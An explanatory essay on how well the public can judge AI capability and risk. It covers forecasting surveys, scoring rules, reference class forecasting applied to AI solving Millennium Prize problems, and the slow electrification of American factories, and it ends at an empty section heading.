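# Can the Public Judge AI Capability and Risk Without a Clear Historical Comparison?

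## What is being judged, by whom, and how judgements are scored

Public judgement of artificial intelligence (AI) means the beliefs that people outside the field hold about what AI systems can do, where the technology is heading and what harm it may cause. Voters, customers and employees act on these beliefs whether or not researchers agree. People can judge most new technologies reasonably well by comparing them with older ones whose records they know. A traveller wary of a new airliner can look up how often earlier airliners crashed, but such comparisons work much less well for AI.

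Suppose a pollster asks a voter whether AI threatens human survival. No earlier technology has a record that answers the question. The voter might think of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, but neither has wiped out humanity, and neither can also write software or teach algebra. Her answer will also be hard to score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. If she answers "probably not", decades may pass before anyone can score her answer, and nobody could score it if AI did cause human extinction.

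Her answer also bundles together several beliefs that a poll records as one.

### Four objects of judgement

The technology being judged is general-purpose AI, meaning AI systems that can do many kinds of task, including ones their makers did not plan for. A chatbot that can draft a contract and debug a spreadsheet fits this definition, but a chess program does not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, uses a similar definition. It lists writing code, making photorealistic images and answering expert-level science questions among the things such systems do well.

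The public has to judge, among other things, AI's current capabilities, meaning what a system can do now under stated conditions. For example, anyone with a particular model and photograph can test whether the model can count the objects in the photograph.

It is harder to judge what AI will be able to do, because the evidence does not exist yet. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute began a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked respondents what share of the problems in FrontierMath the best AI system would solve by the start of 2031. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Bengio and colleagues think overall progress to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply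 if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

People also judge the effects AI will have once it is in use, such as the percentage of US working hours in which workers get help from generative AI. These effects depend only partly on capability. At the end of 2024, Waymo's cars could already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in parts of a few American cities, but Murphy and colleagues estimated that such cars provided about 0.27% of the country's ride-hailing trips. Someone who correctly judged what the cars could do could still have been very wrong about how much they had changed.

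The final judgement is about how likely harms are and how bad they would be. Bengio and colleagues sort harms into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks), malfunctions (including loss of human control over a system) and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. The voter's question about survival belongs here, but she can hardly answer it without assuming something about how capable AI will become and how widely people will rely on it. Two voters who both say "yes, it is a threat" may share almost none of those assumptions.

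### Questions of fact and questions of value

How many FrontierMath problems a system solves in 2030 is a question of fact, and so is the probability of a catastrophe, although we may not learn the answer for a long time. Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is worth accepting for faster medical research is a question of value. Two voters could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do, if one has a child with an incurable disease and wants development to speed up while the other wants it stopped. No forecasting record can settle their disagreement. Experts can usefully tell both voters what each course would probably lead to, but they have no more authority than anyone else on how much risk is acceptable.

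Most live policy questions mix fact and value. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. How often each mistake is likely to happen is a factual question, but which mistake is worse depends on what one cares about. Their report makes no policy recommendations. Judging how bad a harm is also involves both fact and value. Statisticians can count the jobs a town loses, but they cannot assign the end of a trade a value that everyone must accept.

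Murphy and colleagues warn that even respondents who take a forecasting survey seriously may use it to express their preferences instead of their beliefs. For example, someone who wants stricter rules for AI has a reason to give a high estimate of its risks. Paying respondents for accuracy is one remedy, but it works only when the question is precise enough to settle, and such questions are hard to write. The LEAP team vetted a question about how much classroom time American pupils would spend with AI teaching tools before putting it to the panel, but still had to discard the answers because respondents had read it in opposite ways.

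### Who "the public" is

In the research on AI, "the public" can mean any of several groups, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

The most familiar judges are survey respondents, who answer a pollster's questions, usually quickly. The Pew Research Center designs the surveys of its large American panel to take ten to fifteen minutes. Users are people who have dealt with AI systems themselves. Bengio and colleagues estimate that there were at least 700 million of them a week at the beginning of 2026. Use was very uneven, with over half the population using AI in some countries and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Members of citizen panels are lay people who hear evidence and discuss it at length before giving a view.

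The members of the public in LEAP were paid forecasters, mostly people who had already stuck with demanding studies by the same institute. They received $8 per survey, spent a median of 29 minutes on each and wrote out their reasons. The researchers recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people without a degree, then weighted the answers to match the American population on age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party. Weighting can correct for a shortage of older people, but not for the panel's greater willingness to complete long forecasting surveys, so this group probably shows what fairly diligent citizens think when given background data and time.

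Superforecasters are a separate group of people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Most of those in LEAP had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Few people would call them the public, but they are a useful comparison because their credibility comes from forecasting skill rather than knowledge of AI.

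### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events she calls 10% likely should happen. We can therefore judge calibration only over many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether 10% was the right probability.

The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. If one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If it had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

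Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), so her expected score is lowest when q equals p. A person who believes the probability is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 30% and 0.30 if she reports 0%. Murphy and colleagues base their accuracy prizes on scoring rules with this property. They also note that if the large prizes go only to the top performers, forecasters may do better by exaggerating, because a bold guess has a better chance of finishing first.

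A forecaster needs more than calibration to get a low score. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days in every 100. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on six. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.15 because he can tell likely wet days from likely dry ones. *Forecast verification*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, lists this ability separately as discrimination. It also distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which lies in helping someone make a better decision.

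Squared units mean little to most readers, so in March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index takes the square root of the Brier score and reverses the scale so that higher is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%, as the forecasting company Good Judgment explains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

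None of this helps voters much. If one person puts the chance of a catastrophe this decade at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.000001, which both look excellent. Yet the difference between 5% and 0.1% might decide whether a government should spend billions on prevention. For rare disasters, the Brier score reliably distinguishes between forecasters only across a great many cases or after the disaster has happened.

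### Judging answers that nobody can mark yet

Two other standards apply before the outcome is known. One is coherence, which means that a person's answers should be consistent with each other. The chance that AI causes a disaster by 2040 cannot be lower than the chance that it does so by 2030, and human extinction cannot be likelier than a category of catastrophe that includes it. Murphy and colleagues apply this kind of test when they ask for a range. If a respondent's "one-in-four chance it is below this" figure is above her middle estimate, they drop her forecast on that question.

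Coherence also requires people to give the same answer when a question is asked in a different format, such as "1 in 1,000" instead of "0.1%". In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed to a passage in the institute's own study in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. People whose answers shift that much with the format are unlikely to have had a settled number in mind. Failing this test shows that something is wrong, but consistent beliefs can still be false.

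The other standard is how people respond to new evidence. Probability theory prescribes how far a belief should move, as well as in which direction. Say the voter gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will run most office work by 2035. She then learns of a result that is four times as likely if this will happen as if it won't. Her odds should rise fourfold to 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. She has ignored the evidence if she stays at 20%, and overreacted if she jumps to 95%.

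People who disagree about AI usually disagree about the "four times" itself, so an outsider can see that someone changed her estimate without being sure she changed it by the right amount. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, illustrates this problem with surveys of AI researchers, whose typical date for human-level AI has moved closer. The shift may reflect what they learned from recent progress, or it may continue an old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years away. According to the review, asking the same people the same questions repeatedly may help separate real updating from noise and show which experts update well.

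### The two forecasting studies

At its launch in 2025, LEAP had 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Participants receive five or six questions roughly every month for at least three years, and some questions repeat annually. They give probabilities or ranges, with written reasons, on subjects from investment and test scores to adoption and social impact. Some questions settle within months, while others run to 2040.

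In a few LEAP questions, respondents predict how the panel itself will later judge AI progress, for instance what percentage of panellists will say at the end of 2030 that it has been "rapid". A respondent who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to say "rapid". That 20% is her forecast of the panel's answers, not her probability of rapid progress. The forum writer titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report, according to comments under its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

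The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants forecast alone, then joined teams that debated the numbers and wrote down the best case for high and low estimates, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the tournament with the institute. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting other participants' answers. They used these predictions as a stand-in for accuracy on questions that will not be resolved for decades. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next batch resolves in 2030. In a separate survey, college graduates, mostly British and American, answered some of the same questions without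 taking part in the debates. They are the tournament's "public", and are more educated than LEAP's.

The experts who agree to take part in such studies are not a random sample either. In LEAP, 28% of the responding experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with catastrophic risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave this group less weight to correct for the difference, and their overall results barely changed. In the XPT, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Comparing experts with superforecasters in that tournament therefore partly means comparing people who had already thought a good deal about catastrophic risk with people who mostly had not.

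## Forecasting from past cases, and what happens when none fits

A person who knows little about a case can still forecast its outcome by looking at how similar cases turned out, a method called reference class forecasting. The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the new one, and the base rate is how often a given outcome occurred among them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in the late 1970s to correct intuitive predictions, which they thought relied too much on impressions of the case at hand.

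### How the method works

Kahneman explained it with a story about a committee he had joined to write a school curriculum. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. He then asked the colleague who knew most about curricula how long comparable teams had taken. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The committee ended up taking eight years. The colleague had known all this when he made his own optimistic guess, but had not thought to use it.

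Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later called the committee's first approach the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case itself. The outside view means forecasting from similar past cases.

Suppose a homeowner wants to know how long her new kitchen will take. She chooses a class, such as kitchen renovations in her city, and finds that they took 12 weeks on average. She then adjusts for what is special about her own kitchen, but only as far as such details have predicted results before. Kahneman and Tversky's version of this adjustment uses the correlation r between earlier guesses and outcomes:

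forecast = class average + r × (guess − class average)

If her builder guesses six weeks and r is 0.4, she should expect 12 + 0.4 × (6 − 12) = 9.6 weeks. If his guesses have been worthless, r is zero and she should expect 12 weeks.

The inside view tends to be too optimistic because a plan usually describes one way for the work to go right. If a project has 20 independent steps and each has a 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all 20 do is about 36%. The record of past projects includes the illnesses and late deliveries that nobody wrote into the plan. Planning in more detail can make forecasts more optimistic still. The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported in 2002 that people who described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who gave only a date expected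 to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, brought the method into public planning. For a proposed Edinburgh tram line, the promoters' basic cost estimate was £255 million. In 2004 reviewers compared it with the record of earlier rail projects. That record implied that a budget of about £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg suspects that some low estimates are deliberate, because a project that looks cheap wins approval more easily. Adjusting an estimate for past overruns corrects for deliberate underestimates as well as honest optimism.

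Forecasting from past cases suits kitchen and tram line projects because many have been finished, and the next one will be carried out in much the same way.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a man of 50 will live to 60. He smokes, runs marathons and lives in Leeds, and smokers, marathon runners and Leeds residents each have their own death rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice gives the insurer little help. She may have good figures for smokers and for marathon runners but hardly any for marathon runners who smoke, and if she keeps narrowing the class, it will eventually contain only this man.

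The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because a believer still needs some basis for her belief and consistency alone won't supply one. He suggested taking conditional probabilities as basic, such as the probability of surviving given that one smokes. There is then no single "true" probability to find, but an insurer still has to set one premium.

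She at least has thousands of deaths to count. For many questions about AI, the most obvious class contains one case or none.

### A worked example: the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved. Grigori Perelman proved it in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

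In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

A simple base rate comes close to the nearer two figures. If solutions arrive at random, at a constant rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one within t years is P = 1 − exp(−t/25). Counting from the survey to the end of each target year gives 9%, 19% and 46%. (This calculation is an illustration and does not come from LEAP.)

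The formula covers a solution by anyone, but the panel was asked about AI. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers that part, and in November 2025 the site's forecasters put the chance at 38%. Multiplying that by 19% gives only about 7% by 2030. The experts' 20% therefore already allowed for AI speeding up progress, or for mathematicians relying heavily on it.

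The match also does not mean that the panellists used the base rate. The middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2030 ranged from 10% to 50%. According to LEAP, experts with low forecasts often cited the record of one solution in 25 years, while those with high forecasts mostly ignored it or thought AI had made it irrelevant. The optimists pointed to AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 18 months. One expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

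Even the figure of one in 25 years is open to dispute. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, told Reynolds that most of the problems are much older than the prize. He estimated their average age at roughly 100 years, with one solved in that time. At one solution a century, the same formula gives 2%, 5% and 14%. But his count is also flawed, because Clay picked these seven problems from those still open in 2000, which excludes every old problem that mathematicians had already solved.

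Mayland did not rely on that rate anyway. He gave 2%, 40% and 80%, and the biggest influence on his forecast was Hassabis's statement.

### What happened in 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The company's AI system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with a smooth flow developing a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the work took 10,000 AI agents. A computer checked the proof step by step in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs.

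On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had written the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

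The median expert had given the event a 10% chance of happening by 2027. It happened about a year after the survey, and again within 11 weeks.

People who knew the field well were surprised too. OpenAI had its model try all six remaining Millennium problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter also reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance of any additional Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026. That was still too low, though the historical rate implied a chance of only about 1% for the less than four months left in the year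 after the Navier–Stokes result.

### Whether the question has resolved

Nothing has officially changed yet because, as Mayland explained to Reynolds, a problem counts as solved for this question only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof released in September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028, and any delay in publication would push that date back.

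The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but awards nothing and defends the "unhurried" pace of evaluation. According to MathWorld, the institute still listed both problems as "active" in late November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from a "pre-AI era". The LEAP question therefore remains open, and under the present rules the answer for 2027 will be no.

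As a result, a panellist who said 10% for 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.01, close to perfect, but the same forecast would score 0.81 if judged by what happened in mathematics. Mayland's 2% was based on the two-year rule, and LEAP found that many other low forecasters cited it. Panellists who had read the rules closely had little reason to go as high as 10%, so many who did were probably answering the simpler question of whether AI would find a proof.

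The words "substantially assist" could also cause problems. Five specialists would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes itself as joint work by mathematicians and AI models, so this test may matter. According to Understanding AI, mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If his proof holds up, some specialists may hesitate to say that the result needed AI.

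Other forecasters answered a stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Someone could have expected the events of 2026 and still given a late date under these requirements.

### Why the historical rate was a poor guide

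The formula assumes that solutions keep arriving at the same rate. But the record from 2000 to 2025 comes from human mathematicians, and only a limited number of them specialize in fluid equations. OpenAI's run lasted about 88 hours and used up to 10,000 agents at once, according to The Pioneer. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as 440 full-time employees work in a year. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a mathematician's, but the number of solutions per year can change abruptly once a company can buy effort on this scale.

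A single surprise would not have shown that the rate had changed, since events with a 9% chance do happen. Two are much stronger evidence, because at a rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of two or more between September 2025 and the end of 2026 is about 0.14%, or one in 700.

Some sceptics had a better argument than the base rate. They thought these problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", as one response quoted by LEAP put it, and that current AI could only recombine known techniques. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that many mathematicians had also assumed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require new theory. Nobody yet knows whether Claude developed any. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". The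 sceptics may have underestimated AI or overestimated how much new theory the problem required.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

In 2025, a forecaster estimating whether AI would solve a Millennium problem could have excluded Perelman's proof as irrelevant because he had no help from AI. AI had not yet solved any of the problems, so the base rate would have been zero, but a short run of failures does not show that success is impossible.

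In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that can be used to estimate the chance of an event even if it has never happened. Suppose that before seeing any evidence we treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). If each year counts as a trial and there have been no successes in n years, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

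This always gives an answer above zero, but the answer depends on when we start counting. If we start when the prizes were announced, AI had gone 25 years without solving a Millennium problem. We could also start in 1956, when AI research got its name, or at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table compares these choices with the earlier ones. For Laplace's rule, we count whole years up to the end of 2025.

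| Basis for the forecast | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution by anyone in 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| One solution by anyone in a century | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Laplace: no AI solution since 1956 | 3% | 7% | 18% |
| Laplace: no AI solution since 2000 | 7% | 16% | 37% |
| Laplace: no AI solution since the end of 2022 | 33% | 56% | 79% |
| Median expert in LEAP | 10% | 20% | 60% |

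The estimates for 2030 range from 5% to 56%, and all of them use true facts and correct arithmetic. Someone who thought chatbots had started a new era in mathematics would have preferred the 2022 start, but her supposedly outside view would then have depended on an inside view, based on some knowledge of chatbots, about when the relevant history began.

Another weakness of Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, within a year. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021). He replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability f, which he chose by looking at loosely related classes of cases. After n failures, the chance of success on the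 next trial is 1/(n + 1/f). Setting f to one half gives Laplace's rule, but Davidson favoured something nearer 1 in 300. After 69 years of failure, that gives a 0.27% chance of success in the next year, compared with 1.4% under Laplace's rule.

Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years. This gave higher estimates because both were growing fast. His central estimate was an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036. The report is now mainly of historical interest, but it accounts for how much effort goes into a problem, which the simple Millennium calculation did not.

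One of Davidson's classes was notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per conjecture per year. For the six Millennium problems still open in 2025, this implies roughly one solution every 28 years, very close to the prize's own record of one in 25 years. Both figures describe human mathematicians, so the arrival of capable AI made both wrong at once, even though their agreement might have reassured a forecaster.

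### The dispute over the outside view

The outside view is still a reasonable habit. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Anyone who discounted bold claims about AI because earlier ones had failed would have been right for decades, without understanding chess programs or mathematics. A voter can discount a chief executive's promise in the same way. Hassabis turned out to be only about two months off, though a rival company reached the goal first. But readers in 2025 could not have learned that from the general record of such promises.

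*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that people now use "outside view" too loosely, applying it not only to reference class forecasting but also to analogies, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and a general distrust of strange-sounding claims. These methods have different strengths. Trend extrapolation did well on AI questions in the XPT, but the evidence from kitchens and tram lines supports only reference class forecasting. Someone who says "on the outside view, AI will turn out like the internet" is drawing an analogy with a single technology, and the label makes that analogy seem more credible than it is. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

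In a comment on the essay, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test. If the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is using an analogy. The work of thousands of AI agents on Navier–Stokes over 88 hours resembles Perelman's work much less than one mathematician's work resembles another's, so by this test even the Millennium base rate was an analogy. Some readers replied that they still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo can agree, since his complaint is about people who claim the track record of reference class forecasting for other methods.

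### Working with several partial classes

When no single class of past cases fits, several usually fit in part, and a forecaster can give each some weight. Suppose that in September 2025 she thought it 70% likely that the old rate of one solution every 25 years would continue, and 30% likely that AI would soon raise it to one every three years. The old rate implies a 19% chance of a solution by the end of 2030, and the faster rate implies 83%. Her forecast is 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 83%, or about 38%, which is close to Mayland's 40%. A colleague who accepted the same historical record but gave the faster rate only a 5% chance would have forecast 22%. They could then discuss whether AI was about to change the rate instead of arguing about the record.

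She can also use events to update her weights. Two or more solutions by the end of 2026 were about 54 times as likely at the faster rate as at the old one. Her probability for the faster rate should therefore rise from 30% to 96% (from odds of 3:7 to about 23:1).

That update is about mathematics, where a computer can check every step of an answer. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. Someone forecasting whether AI will run most office work by 2035 can use the proofs of 2026 as one partial class of past cases, because they are evidence of how quickly AI can master difficult tasks. The spread of earlier office software is evidence of how quickly employers change the way they work, and the record of technology companies' promises helps in judging how far to trust the people selling the systems.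 The forecaster would need all three and would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

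## Why the social effects of a general-purpose technology are hard to foresee

A forecaster who knew exactly what AI would be able to do in 2035 would still not know how many office clerks would have jobs, because that also depends on what employers, courts and customers do with the technology. Their choices are especially hard to foresee when a technology has many uses.

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the name "general-purpose technology" to any technology that spreads into most parts of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and helps the industries that use it make their own inventions. Their standard example is the electric motor, which cut factories' energy bills and also let engineers design better factories.

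An AI system can count as general-purpose AI as soon as it is built, but AI becomes a general-purpose technology only if much of the economy uses it and builds on it. Economists have sometimes applied the second label loosely. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) reviewed a list ranging from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and doubted that so many separate technological revolutions could have fit into human history.

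### From capability to social effect

Suppose an AI system can settle a routine household insurance claim as accurately as a clerk. An insurer will compare the system's cost per claim, including the wages of whoever checks its work, with the cost of a clerk's time. If the system costs more, insurers will keep using clerks. If it costs less, some will adopt it and others will wait, perhaps because they have four years left on a contract for their current software.

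Insurers that adopt AI for handling claims may gain little until they also change their claim forms and how clerks and managers divide the work. Legislators may have to decide who pays when the system wrongly refuses a claim. If filing a claim takes two minutes instead of an hour, customers will claim for losses they used to ignore. If AI halves the staff time per claim and the number of claims doubles, the insurer needs as many clerks as before.

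Forecasting the social effects of a general-purpose technology requires predicting five things: its capability, its cost, its adoption, the complementary changes in firms and law, and people's responses. A forecaster with an independent 80% chance of being right about each has only a 33% chance of being right about all five. Sometimes two of her errors cancel out and her final answer is still right, but she can't rely on that.

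### Why inventors misjudge uses

The people closest to a technology have often been wrong about how it would be used. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected examples in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* in the mid-1990s. Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages between two points. A future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of no regular use for public broadcasts except Sunday sermons. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, *The New York Times* put the news in a radio column on an inside page and suggested the device might improve hearing aids.

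Rosenberg thought much of the difficulty comes from how bad new technologies are at first. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw little market for computers, and Rosenberg points out that Watson was probably right about computers like ENIAC. But Watson overlooked how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become. Specialists make the same mistake about their own subjects. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would be impractical because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

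An invention's usefulness may also depend on a second invention that does not exist yet. Bell's patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to telephone calls. To see its value, they would have needed to foresee optical fibre that could carry the light over long distances. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000.

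People tend to picture a new technology as a helper for the old one. In the 1830s they expected railways to feed traffic to the canals, and Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Knowing how a machine works does little to prevent this mistake. Howard Aiken, who built some of the earliest computers, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing.

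Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and he deliberately chose technologies that turned out to be important. Such a list will mostly feature people who expected too little, because it leaves out those who correctly dismissed technologies that failed. His one prominent example of a disappointment is Concorde, which flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars. The examples show that people can badly misjudge how a technology will be used, but a voter can't use them to determine whether today's predictions about AI are more likely to be too low or too high.

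People can discover uses for AI faster than Marconi's customers could for radio. They can try a new idea for a chatbot by typing a request, while a mill owner with a new idea for steam had to build something. But trying a use is only the first step, and in the best-studied example the later steps took about 40 years.

### How American factories switched to electricity

Commercial dynamos, which generate electricity, date from the early 1880s, and a factory first used an electric motor in about 1884. Adoption was slow at first. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Steam engines still provided around 80% (Devine, 1983). Electricity's share of factory power had passed half by 1919 and was close to 80% by 1929.

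Early electric motors did not change much because factory owners replaced the power source but kept the layout. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected them to the machines. Many owners switched to "group drive", in which an electric motor turned a section of shafting that served a group of machines. This saved some energy, but every machine still had to stand where a shaft could reach it.

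The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so engineers could make them lighter and put everything on one floor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But few owners would tear down a working factory to get these benefits. Electricity from regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper in real terms until after about 1914, and many firms waited for the investment boom of the 1920s to build new plants.

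The results eventually showed up in total factor productivity, which measures output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. David and Wright report that it grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. A statistician in 1919 who extended the previous trend would have forecast a gain of at most about 10% over the next decade, but the actual gain was 76%.

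War and then new immigration laws contributed to the change along with electricity. They ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring and kept workers for longer. This suited the new plants, where one unreliable worker could disrupt everyone else. Even an engineer who understood motors perfectly could not have predicted this outcome in 1900 without also foreseeing a world war and a change in immigration law.

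### The productivity J-curve

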